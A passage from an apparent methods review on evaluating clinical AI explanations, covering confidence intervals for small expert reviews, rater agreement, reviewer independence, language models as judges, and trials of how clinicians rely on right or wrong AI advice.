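|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 12 | 74% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 96% |

Developers who only want to show that the error rate is below some limit can use a one-sided test, which needs slightly fewer cases. A model with a 5% error rate has a 4.8% chance of making no errors in 59 cases, so 59 error-free cases exclude a rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Excluding a rate above 1% takes 299 error-free cases. If the reviewer finds one error, excluding a rate above 5% takes 93 cases instead of 59.

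The interval also depends on what counts as a pass. *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system and a physician agreed in 21 of 21 skin cases, with an interval starting at 83.9%. The interval is calculated correctly, but a case counted as agreement if the AI's list of possible diagnoses overlapped at all with the physician's final list, which the physician had made by editing the AI's. The AI and the physician agreed on the most likely diagnosis in 15 of the 21 cases.

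Even a large sample doesn't help if the test is circular. In *CORE-Acu*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report no safety violations in 1,000 cases for a language model that recommends acupuncture points, with an interval whose upper limit is 0.37%. A program checked each recommendation against more than 1,200 rules, such as points to avoid in pregnancy, and sent any violation back for rewriting. After five failed attempts, it would have withheld the recommendation and asked for human confirmation. The test used the same rules to define a violation, so a result of zero was almost certain. The interval doesn't account for dangers that the rules leave out.

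### Twenty-three judgements on four slides

The neuropathologist approved 23 concepts in the brain tumour review, but these are not 23 independent observations. Concepts on the same slide come from the same tissue and the same run of the model, and a reviewer who finds the diagnosis convincing will probably judge every concept listed under it more favourably. If the 23 approvals were independent, the interval for the approval rate would start at 85% instead of 40%.

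Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the average number of judgements per slide (23 / 4 = 5.75), and ρ is the correlation between judgements on the same slide. Dividing 23 by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

| ρ | Independent observations | Interval starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 85% |
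| 0.2 | 11.8 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 58% |
| 1 | 4 | 40% |

The formula is only a rough guide with so few slides, and nobody can estimate ρ from a review in which every judgement was the same. It can still help in deciding how to extend a review. If ρ is 0.5, asking about twice as many concepts per slide raises the effective number from 6.8 to 7.4, but reviewing twice as many slides raises it to 13.6.

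Larger studies pool judgements in the same way. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on clinical guidelines and had two physicians compare its explanations with GPT-5's on 30 cases. For each of four qualities, the physicians chose the better explanation or called a tie. Both physicians read ten of the cases and one physician read each of the others, which produced 160 judgements. The physicians called 39 ties and preferred MedGuideX in 93 of the other 121 judgements (77%).

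Treating the 121 judgements that weren't ties as independent gives an interval of 69% to 84% for MedGuideX's win rate. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between judgements of the same case widens the interval to 65% to 89%. MedGuideX still leads after this correction, but its lead looks smaller if ties are counted, since the physicians preferred it in 58% of all judgements. Half of the judgements on faithfulness to the case evidence were ties, so the reported win rate of 85% on that measure is based on 20 judgements.

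### Reviewing only the cases a model got right

Shen and colleagues chose the 30 cases from those that both models had diagnosed correctly, and they showed the physicians the right answer. This is a sensible way to compare the quality of two explanations without mixing in accuracy. It can't show how often MedGuideX reasons badly, because the model was right on only 41% of the test cases and the physicians could therefore see none of the other 59%. (The published sample page from the questionnaire does show one explanation with a wrong diagnosis. Either that page is only an illustration or the filter let some errors through.)

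The brain tumour review also used only correctly classified slides. Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, and its traces contain a serious flaw in 5% of the correct cases and 50% of the wrong ones. The overall rate of flawed traces is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. A review of only the correct cases would estimate the rate at 5% and miss the roughly 70% of flawed traces that occur in wrong cases. A large gap between correct and wrong cases is realistic, since physicians' ratings of MedGemma's reasoning on skin cases fell sharply when its answer was wrong.

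### A strict reviewer or a bad trace?

With one reviewer, a low mark could mean a bad trace or a strict reviewer. In Panagoulias and colleagues' study, one physician agreed with the AI's leading diagnosis in 13 of 16 cases and the other in 2 of 5. No case went to both physicians, so we can't tell whether the second was stricter, had harder cases, or differed from the first by chance.

Asking a reviewer to compare two traces for the same case removes the effect of the reviewer's strictness, which applies to both traces, but not the effect of their taste. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, one of the two physicians said they preferred the new method's style of explanation.

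With two or more reviewers, researchers can measure agreement. The raw percentage is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, so most studies report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two pathologists each mark necrosis as present on 80% of slides, and give the same answer on 85%. If each had chosen that 80% at random, they would have agreed on average on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of slides. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. If each had marked necrosis on half the slides, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. A pathologist who wrote "present" every time without looking would agree with a colleague on 80% of slides, but kappa would be 0.

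For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the traces. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, had three clinicians rate diagnostic explanations and report an ICC of 0.63. That figure is for the average of the three clinicians' ratings. The usual formula for the reliability of k raters is

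R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater. Setting R to 0.63 and k to 3 gives an r of 0.36. So nearly two-thirds of the variation in a single clinician's scores would come from the clinician or from noise. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven clinicians.

Agreement can stay low even after reviewers talk. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed how six clinicians in Rwanda rated answers to health workers' questions. Pairs of clinicians separately scored the answers on 11 criteria, using a five-point scale, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. After discussion, their average weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more, was 0.32. One possible reason is that most answers earned similar scores, so a one-point difference was large compared with the spread. The researchers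 dropped the 18 cases the clinicians couldn't settle, which makes the agreement look better than it was.

### What a match or mismatch means when specialists differ

Some of the findings that models use as concepts are harder to recognise reliably than others. In Bunnell and colleagues' breast study, for example, the two radiologists agreed fairly well on the margin of a lump but poorly on posterior features.

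Some simple algebra shows what this does to a review. Suppose two specialists agree on a yes-or-no finding in 80% of cases. Assume that the finding has a true answer and that each specialist is right with probability a, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.8,

which gives a = 0.89. A perfect model would match either specialist only 89% of the time, and a reviewer would mark it wrong in the other 11% of cases. A model that matched one specialist 97% of the time would have to share many of that specialist's mistakes. This can easily happen if the same person labelled the training data.

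Now suppose the model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the specialist's. The two disagree in about 15% of cases, and the model is right in about 70% of those. In practice, errors are rarely independent. Specialists who trained together may make the same mistakes and so agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the right answer, but say nobody can test this without an objective definition of "correct".

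Medicine has such a definition for some findings. A laboratory stain can settle whether a tumour expresses synaptophysin, and a biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer. For a finding such as "posterior features", the best available standard may be the majority view of several specialists who read the image separately. A reviewer can then report three categories instead of two: the model agreed with a clear majority, disagreed with one, or answered a case on which the specialists were split.

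### Independent of what?

Developers often describe a reviewer as "independent" without explaining what the reviewer was independent of. At least four conditions matter:

- The reviewer isn't an author and doesn't work for the developers.
- The reviewer didn't choose the concepts or label the training data.
- The reviewer formed an opinion of the case before seeing the model's output.
- Somebody else picked the cases, preferably at random.

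In published studies, the reviewers are often not independent of the work they judge, or the paper leaves this unclear. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* identifies its two physician reviewers as S.D. and G.E.B., the initials of co-authors Simo Du and Gabriel Erion-Barner. The radiologist who scored XpertXAI's chest X-ray explanations may have been scoring their own list of concepts. Xu and colleagues had three senior practitioners correct a sample of the training data and three score the finished model, but they don't say whether these were the same people.

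Reviewers who know what result the researchers hope for tend to read ambiguous cases in its favour, and those who helped choose the concepts will rarely object that one is missing. This doesn't imply dishonesty, and their reviews can still be useful. A co-author may be the only available expert on a rare tumour, and someone who helped choose the concepts can still spot a wrong score.

The third condition is the easiest to meet and perhaps the most neglected. The physicians who reviewed the 21 skin cases started from the AI's report, so they had to delete or replace its suggestions to disagree with it. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for another Rwandan study, each reviewing doctor instead reads a transcript of the consultation and independently makes a diagnosis and writes a treatment plan. The 12 doctors are assigned to panels of three and first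 train on ten simulated cases.

Reviewers should also work independently of one another, at least at first. Xu and colleagues report only a consensus score for their three practitioners, so readers can't see how much the three disagreed. Williams and colleagues didn't have the clinicians' scores from before the discussions either.

### Five recent reviews

| Review | Cases | How researchers chose them | Reviewers per case |
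|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (acupuncture) | 4 | Hand-picked as complex | 3, reported as a consensus |
| *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* | 12 pairs | At random, half misdiagnosed by both methods | 2 |
| Panagoulias and colleagues (skin) | 21 | From a public dataset | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues (mixed diagnoses) | 30 pairs | Only those both models got right | 1 for 20 cases, 2 for 10 |
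| Zhan and colleagues (mixed diagnoses) | 50 | At random within each specialty | 3 |

Xu and colleagues say that they use their review of four cases to find concrete ways in which models fail, not to test a hypothesis. That is a good use of a small sample, but they then draw a fairly strong lesson from it. The practitioners gave GPT-4o 10 out of 10 for its acupuncture prescriptions but only 2 for its diagnoses, which they call a "memorization trap", in which a model gives the right answer but not the reasons for it.

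The pattern disappears in Xu and colleagues' larger test, where GPT-5.2 graded 1,000 cases on the same scale and gave GPT-4o 7.2 for both. When the five scores are added up, CORE-Acu's lead over the model GLM-4.6 also shrinks, from about 12 points out of 50 on the four cases to 0.7 on the thousand. Either the four cases were unusual or GPT-5.2's grading missed differences that the practitioners saw. Xu and colleagues say that the larger test corroborates the smaller one, but it supports only the direction of the result.

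The 12-pair study had a better sample because it included wrong diagnoses. Its physicians trusted the new method more in 66.7% of comparisons and the older one in 16.7%, which fits 16 and 4 of 24 ratings, with 4 undecided. If all 24 ratings were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. But two physicians rated each pair. If they always agreed, the result would amount to 8 pairs to 2, and the chance would be 11%. The evidence favours the new method, but how strongly depends on how often the two physicians agreed. The physicians also found factual errors in 37.5% of the new method's traces, which may matter more to a hospital than which method they preferred.

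Zhan and colleagues ran the strongest of the five. They tested a way to train language models to set out a diagnosis as a structured argument, with evidence, reasons, alternatives and a statement of uncertainty. Three board-certified clinicians rated explanations in random order without knowing which method had produced them. The new method scored 71 out of 100, and the best alternative scored 61. Readers can judge how much weight these scores deserve because the study used random sampling and blinding and published an ICC. But the review measures only how good the arguments look to clinicians. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their models can reach correct diagnoses through flawed reasoning, and they leave a targeted check for this to later work.

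### Language models as reviewers

Researchers increasingly use language models as reviewers because specialists are slow and expensive. The Rwandan clinicians earned about $9.17 per answer, while the most expensive language model that Williams and colleagues tried cost about 12 cents. If the model judges as well as a clinician, a developer could use it at that price to review every case and avoid the small-sample problem.

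Williams and colleagues gave five models the clinicians' scoring guide and four examples of human scores. GPT-5 was much harsher than the clinicians (its odds of giving a higher score were about a third of theirs), and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more generous (nearly six times their odds). Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, but its scores were equivalent to the clinicians' on only 4 of 11 criteria, and those of a weighted panel of models were equivalent on 5. The models gave virtually every answer a perfect score on potential demographic bias, but the clinicians did not. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

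Agreement was higher among the models (average kappa 0.53) than among the clinicians (0.32), and lowest between models and clinicians (0.22). Repeated runs of the same model had a kappa of 0.90. That consistency is useful, but it means that three runs of one model are not equivalent to the judgments of three people. Zhan and colleagues' automated scores come from three runs of a single model, with the random variation in its output turned off.

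Their study also shows that automated scores can correlate well with clinicians' scores and still disagree with them about the main result. The correlation was 0.74, and Zhan and colleagues write that the two rankings mirror each other. But the automated judge scored the new method and its closest rival within 0.4 points of each other at every model size, while the clinicians scored them 10 points apart. The order of the two weaker methods was also reversed, with the one that relied on prompting three to five points ahead in the automated scores and three points behind in the clinicians' scores.

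Language models judge answers better when the criteria are concrete. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.852). Williams and colleagues note that a model and physicians also agreed closely on OpenAI's HealthBench, which uses yes-or-no questions written for each case. Models sometimes catch errors that people miss. *Artificial Authority*, a review of the field, describes a model that flagged drugs not used for asthma in an answer that human reviewers had passed.

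Independence matters for automated judges too. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 both to fill in missing reasoning steps in CORE-Acu's training data and to grade CORE-Acu's reasoning. Zhan and colleagues used their automated score both to select training examples and to grade the trained model, which makes their evaluation by blinded clinicians especially valuable. Neither a language model nor a specialist can tell from the trace alone whether the diagnosis depended on the findings listed. Language models are probably best used to screen thousands of traces for contradictions and missing evidence, and to pass the suspicious ones to specialists along with a random sample of the rest.

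### A design for a stronger review

A developer of a breast ultrasound model could run a much more informative review with 120 cases and six radiologists from other hospitals.

Somebody outside the development team would freeze the model, then randomly draw 60 correctly diagnosed and 60 misdiagnosed cases from patients whose images were not used in training. If all 60 cases in a group are error-free, that is just enough to exclude an error rate above 5% in that group. Because misdiagnoses are far more common in this sample than in ordinary practice, the analyst has to weight the two groups by their real frequency when estimating an overall rate. Developers of a model for a rare disease may have fewer than 60 misdiagnosed cases, but they can use all of them and report a wider interval.

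The radiologists would practise together on ten other cases to settle what each concept means. Each would then read the 120 images alone, without seeing any model output, and record the diagnosis and whether each concept is present, absent or impossible to determine. They couldn't change their readings after submitting them. Because the model wouldn't have influenced these readings, they could serve as a standard for its concept scores. They would also show which concepts the radiologists disagree about.

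Only then would the radiologists see a trace for each case and judge whether it is sound. Half of the traces would be decoys, in equal numbers of three kinds:

- the model's trace for a different patient with the same predicted diagnosis
- the model's own trace with its most important concept reversed
- a trace that the organisers write themselves, from findings that radiologists have confirmed in the image, without using the model's concept scores

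For each case, three radiologists would see the real trace and the other three a decoy, and the two groups would alternate between cases. Each trace would get three ratings, and no radiologist could compare two traces for the same image. Three ratings per trace is a compromise, since ratings as noisy as those in Zhan and colleagues' study would require seven.

Decoys let the organisers measure how often the radiologists pass merely plausible traces. The earlier calculation of what a passed review is worth assumed a rate of 90%. If the radiologists approve 90% of the real traces but only 30% of those with a reversed concept, they are clearly checking the findings against the image. They will probably approve most of the traces the organisers wrote, because the findings in those are true. If they approve those about as often as the real ones, their approval can't show that the model used the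 findings it listed, and the developer needs intervention tests to show that. With 40 decoys of each kind, the margin of error on such a comparison is at least 12 percentage points, so the review can detect only large differences.

The organisers should publish the pass mark before anyone rates a trace. They should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole patients, so that six ratings of one patient don't count as six patients. They should report raw agreement, kappa and how often radiologists marked each concept present, and publish every trace that failed. The review involves 720 readings, which would cost about $6,600 at the rate the Rwandan clinicians earned and probably several times that for radiologists in richer countries.

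## Do clinicians notice a wrong model when they can read its concepts?

Radiologists in an expert review know they are looking for faults. A doctor using the same model in a clinic is trying to diagnose a patient, has less time, and may see the model's answer before forming an opinion. To learn whether doctors would notice a wrong model in the clinic, researchers have to give them one deliberately and compare what they do with and without an explanation.

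### Predictions from deliberately biased models

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Six of the cases came with an AI's predictions, some from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map on the chest X-ray with each prediction, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

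| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who had heat maps lost 2.3 fewer points than those without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The interval is also consistent with heat maps removing more than half of the harm, so it is safer to say that they gave no reliable protection. At these rates, a hospital would do better to switch off a model that was biased for more than about a third of its patients, even if the model came with heat maps.

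Jabbour said in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that researchers still need better tools for explaining a model's decisions in terms clinicians understand. Explaining those decisions through concepts with clinical names is an obvious candidate.

### Liking, trusting and relying correctly

Later studies measure three outcomes that writers often merge: whether clinicians like an explanation (find it clear or useful), whether they trust the model (feel it is probably right), and whether they rely on it correctly (accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones). Only correct reliance shows whether clinicians can verify the model, because an explanation can make people like and trust a model that is wrong.

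Even a clinician's overall accuracy can hide a failure to verify. For a yes-or-no diagnosis,

accuracy = m × A + (1 − m) × R,

where m is the model's accuracy, A the share of its right answers that clinicians accept, and R the share of its wrong answers that they reject. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and clinicians accept 90% of its right answers and reject half of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Now add an explanation that only makes them more trusting, so that A rises to 95% and R falls to 30%. Their accuracy is still 82%, but they now miss 70% of the model's mistakes. A study that measured only trust would call this explanation a success.

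In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers gave clinicians insulin doses with scrambled explanations in ten cases, without telling them. This is a good way to test whether clinicians read explanations critically, but the researchers mixed two outcomes by scoring the results on a weighted combination of dose accuracy and confidence. The score therefore depends partly on how sure the clinicians felt.

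*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues) proposes a separate measure of appropriate reliance. The study tested it with ten sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions lowered their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The effect of explanations varied between sonographers, which an average over ten people can easily hide.

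### Melanoma criteria from dermatologists' own vocabulary

Two studies of melanoma offer the most direct evidence on explanations made of clinical concepts. In the earlier one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that looks for established criteria in magnified skin images, such as white lines or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria, and otherwise diagnoses a nevus, a harmless mole. A dermatologist who knows this rule can do an intervention mentally. If the model detects exactly two criteria but one isn't actually in the image, the answer should be "nevus".

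The 116 clinicians who finished the study, nearly all of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart. They had no help the first time and saw the model's diagnosis the second time. The third time, they also saw its criteria and an outline of where it had found them.

| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
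| Agreement with the model, all cases | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone clearly helped. Adding the criteria gained another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Clinicians agreed with the model significantly more often when they could read its criteria. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points, which may also be chance (interval −1.2 to 10.9). If the model was right on 81% of the images, which was its balanced accuracy on the test set, clinicians accepted about 80% of its right answers without the criteria and 82% with them. These figures provide no evidence that the criteria helped clinicians notice errors, since clinicians still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong diagnoses.

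Chanda and colleagues report that the criteria raised clinicians' confidence by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%. The scores in the paper imply smaller increases, with trust rising from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8. The reported percentages are larger probably because they average the percentage change for each image. If a clinician's trust rises from 4 to 8 on one image (+100%) and falls from 8 to 4 on another (−50%), the average percentage change is +25%, although average trust is the same.

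Clinicians' trust was also more closely related to whether the model agreed with them than to the strength of its evidence. They rated their trust at 7.6 on average when the model's diagnosis matched theirs and 4.8 when it didn't. Their trust was almost the same whether the model had strong evidence for at least one criterion (6.95) or only weak evidence (6.96).

The clinicians may have found it hard to use the criteria as a check, because dermatologists often choose different ones. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the criteria that two clinicians chose for the same image overlapped by 0.28 on average, and the model's criteria overlapped with a clinician's by 0.27. Chanda and colleagues call this strong alignment, and the model did agree with clinicians about as much as they agreed with each other. But because clinicians differ this much, a dermatologist who can't see a criterion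 the model lists has little reason to conclude that the model is wrong.

For harmless moles, the model's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen this term for most of the harmless moles. The term nearly restates the diagnosis, so checking it amounts to making the diagnosis again.

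### What dermatologists looked at

The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a benefit from adding explanations. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the model's diagnosis alone, and again at least two weeks later with its explanation added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

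The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a clear gain and the earlier one didn't. The newer model was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. These suggestions are reasonable, and the result is the best evidence so far that concept explanations can improve specialists' diagnoses. In both studies, however, every participant saw the explanations in the last round, on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the change could come from practice or closer attention.

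The newer model also computes its diagnosis differently. Dermatologists had annotated criteria for only some of the available images, so the researchers added a separate diagnosis output that could learn from all of them. The model now predicts the diagnosis and the criteria separately from the same image features, as MedCBR does. The clearer gain in accuracy therefore came from the design in which the diagnosis doesn't depend on the displayed criteria. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

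Cameras recorded where the dermatologists looked. With explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 16.7 points per image when they agreed with the model and 22.7 when they disagreed. Without explanations, the averages were 14.2 and 19.6. Chanda and colleagues interpret the higher numbers during disagreement as deeper engagement with disputed cases. If so, dermatologists check the model most carefully when they already doubt it. A mistake that the model and the dermatologist both make would get less attention, with or without explanations.

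### Wrong advice with convincing reasons

Language models can now give clinical reasons for any diagnosis, and several recent experiments plant errors in such advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for one group and inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases for the other.

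Three physicians who didn't know which group was which graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the loss among those who read it may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

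Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, that separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice.

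| Advice | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that raised people's accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong, as the formula predicts for explanations that increase trust without helping anyone verify the AI's answers. People gained accuracy overall because the AI was usually right. With the written explanations, they would have lost accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 61% of the time.

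The written explanations sometimes described an ambiguous feature as if it clearly met a criterion for melanoma, but they rarely included invented findings. The AI misclassified one harmless but irregular mole, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, colour and border, the signs that doctors teach patients to look for. A concept trace could mislead in the same way, by combining partly true findings with a wrong diagnosis.

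In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely skin disease from a photograph. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice did not mislead the physicians, and that they did best when shown only the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as "resilient" to the AI's errors, which Xu attributes to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it.

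This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy much. Most of them can't have had the right diagnosis in mind to check the AI against. With AI, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, but copying every suggestion would have scored about 79%, so they rejected much of the good advice as well as the bad.

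In both groups, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion first did worse than people who made their own diagnosis first. A hospital could easily have doctors diagnose first with any concept-based model by hiding the trace until they have recorded an opinion.

Beginners seem especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

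The format of a written explanation can affect how well clinicians judge a model's advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists received advice from a language model in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the advice. A list of possible diagnoses, a format radiologists use every day, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, so a familiar format doesn't necessarily help people check advice. The step-by-step result also counts against the general claim that written reasons only make people more credulous.

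### Right answers that clinicians ignore

Rejecting a right answer can harm a patient as much as accepting a wrong one. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding in the same 50 head CT scans in three sessions. They had no AI in one session, a prediction in another, and a prediction with the suspected bleeding marked on the scan in a third, with the cases in random order. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the study. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians, and that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

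Ignoring correct advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did. The marks made participants less likely to ignore correct advice, and they improved both performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with accurate marked advice compared with no AI, so the figure includes the benefit of the prediction itself.

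The main finding depends partly on the mix of cases. The model was 80% accurate, so each participant saw 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones. A participant who would otherwise have been correct makes five errors by ignoring an eighth of the right predictions or by following half of the wrong ones. If a model were wrong more often, following it would cause more errors. The finding is still relevant to hospitals, which are likely to choose models that are usually right.

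*Calibrating Reliance* reports similar results from simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis and then saw an AI's. Their accuracy rose by only two percentage points on average. Their rate of appropriate reliance was well below 50%, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. That is a mistake when the doctor and the model use the same X-ray, because a misleading shadow can lead both to the same error.

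An explanation can therefore help by persuading doctors to accept right answers. Heat maps have a mixed record of doing this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

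It is also unclear who benefits most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment by Gaube's group suggesting that explained advice may be most useful to doctors who aren't imaging specialists. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of skin microscopy gained slightly more from the criteria, but the eye-tracking study found no link with years of experience.

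### What a clinician can check

The marks on the brain scans probably worked because the marked finding was itself the diagnosis. If the AI reports bleeding at a certain spot, a radiologist can look there and see whether there is blood, without knowing how the model found it.

Few diagnoses are that direct. A heat map marks an area without identifying the feature in it, and Chanda and colleagues warn that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model used it. A concept trace describes a specific feature, such as "black dots at the edge", and a dermatologist can find that the description is false. This is an advantage over heat maps, but how much it helps depends on the kind of error.

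A misread finding is the easiest to catch, because a radiologist can see that a lump scored as "spiculated" has a smooth margin.

Sometimes a model gets every finding right and the diagnosis wrong. For example, it may correctly report that a breast lesion has spiculated margins and wrongly call it cancer, because some harmless lesions have them too. A radiologist who checks the model's findings and sees that they are accurate may become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. A heat map of the same lesion would be less persuasive because it gives no reason for the diagnosis.

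The diagnosis may also depend on something outside the trace, as it did for Jabbour and colleagues' biased models. A side-by-side version of the model that predicted pneumonia from age might show an 82-year-old with clear lungs a score of 0.1 for "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid) next to a diagnosis of pneumonia, and an attentive doctor would notice the contradiction. But if a language model wrote the trace, its text might make the contradiction seem reasonable, as MedCBR's did for some breast images. And if the patient had consolidation from another cause, the trace would have no visible fault.

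### Corrections that clinicians make themselves

No published experiment appears to have measured whether clinicians catch a concept bottleneck model's wrong diagnoses when they correct its concepts themselves. The knee X-ray and NeRD experiments took their corrections from stored annotations. Participants in both melanoma studies could read the criteria but not change them. A prostate MRI study of interactive concept explanations may come closest, but it had only seven radiologists.

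Using stored annotations to correct a model probably makes correction look easier than it is, because a clinician has to notice each error first and may also change findings that the model had right. If dermatologists choose criteria as differently as those in the 2024 study did, they would make different corrections to the same trace and could reach different diagnoses.

A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to one of three versions of the same model: the diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with concepts they can read, or the diagnosis with concepts they can change. Before seeing the model's output, each clinician would record their own opinion. The test would include cases where the model misreads a finding, cases where it reads the findings correctly but gives the wrong diagnosis, and cases where its diagnosis depends on a planted shortcut. The researchers would report separately how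 often each group accepted correct diagnoses, how often it rejected wrong ones, and how it rated the model for trust and usefulness.

Such a trial is feasible. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 50% in the share of wrong diagnoses that clinicians reject, researchers need about 170 independent judgements of wrong diagnoses in each group. If each clinician saw four wrong diagnoses among 20 cases, each group would need at least 43 clinicians, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The 2024 melanoma study recruited nearly that many in total.
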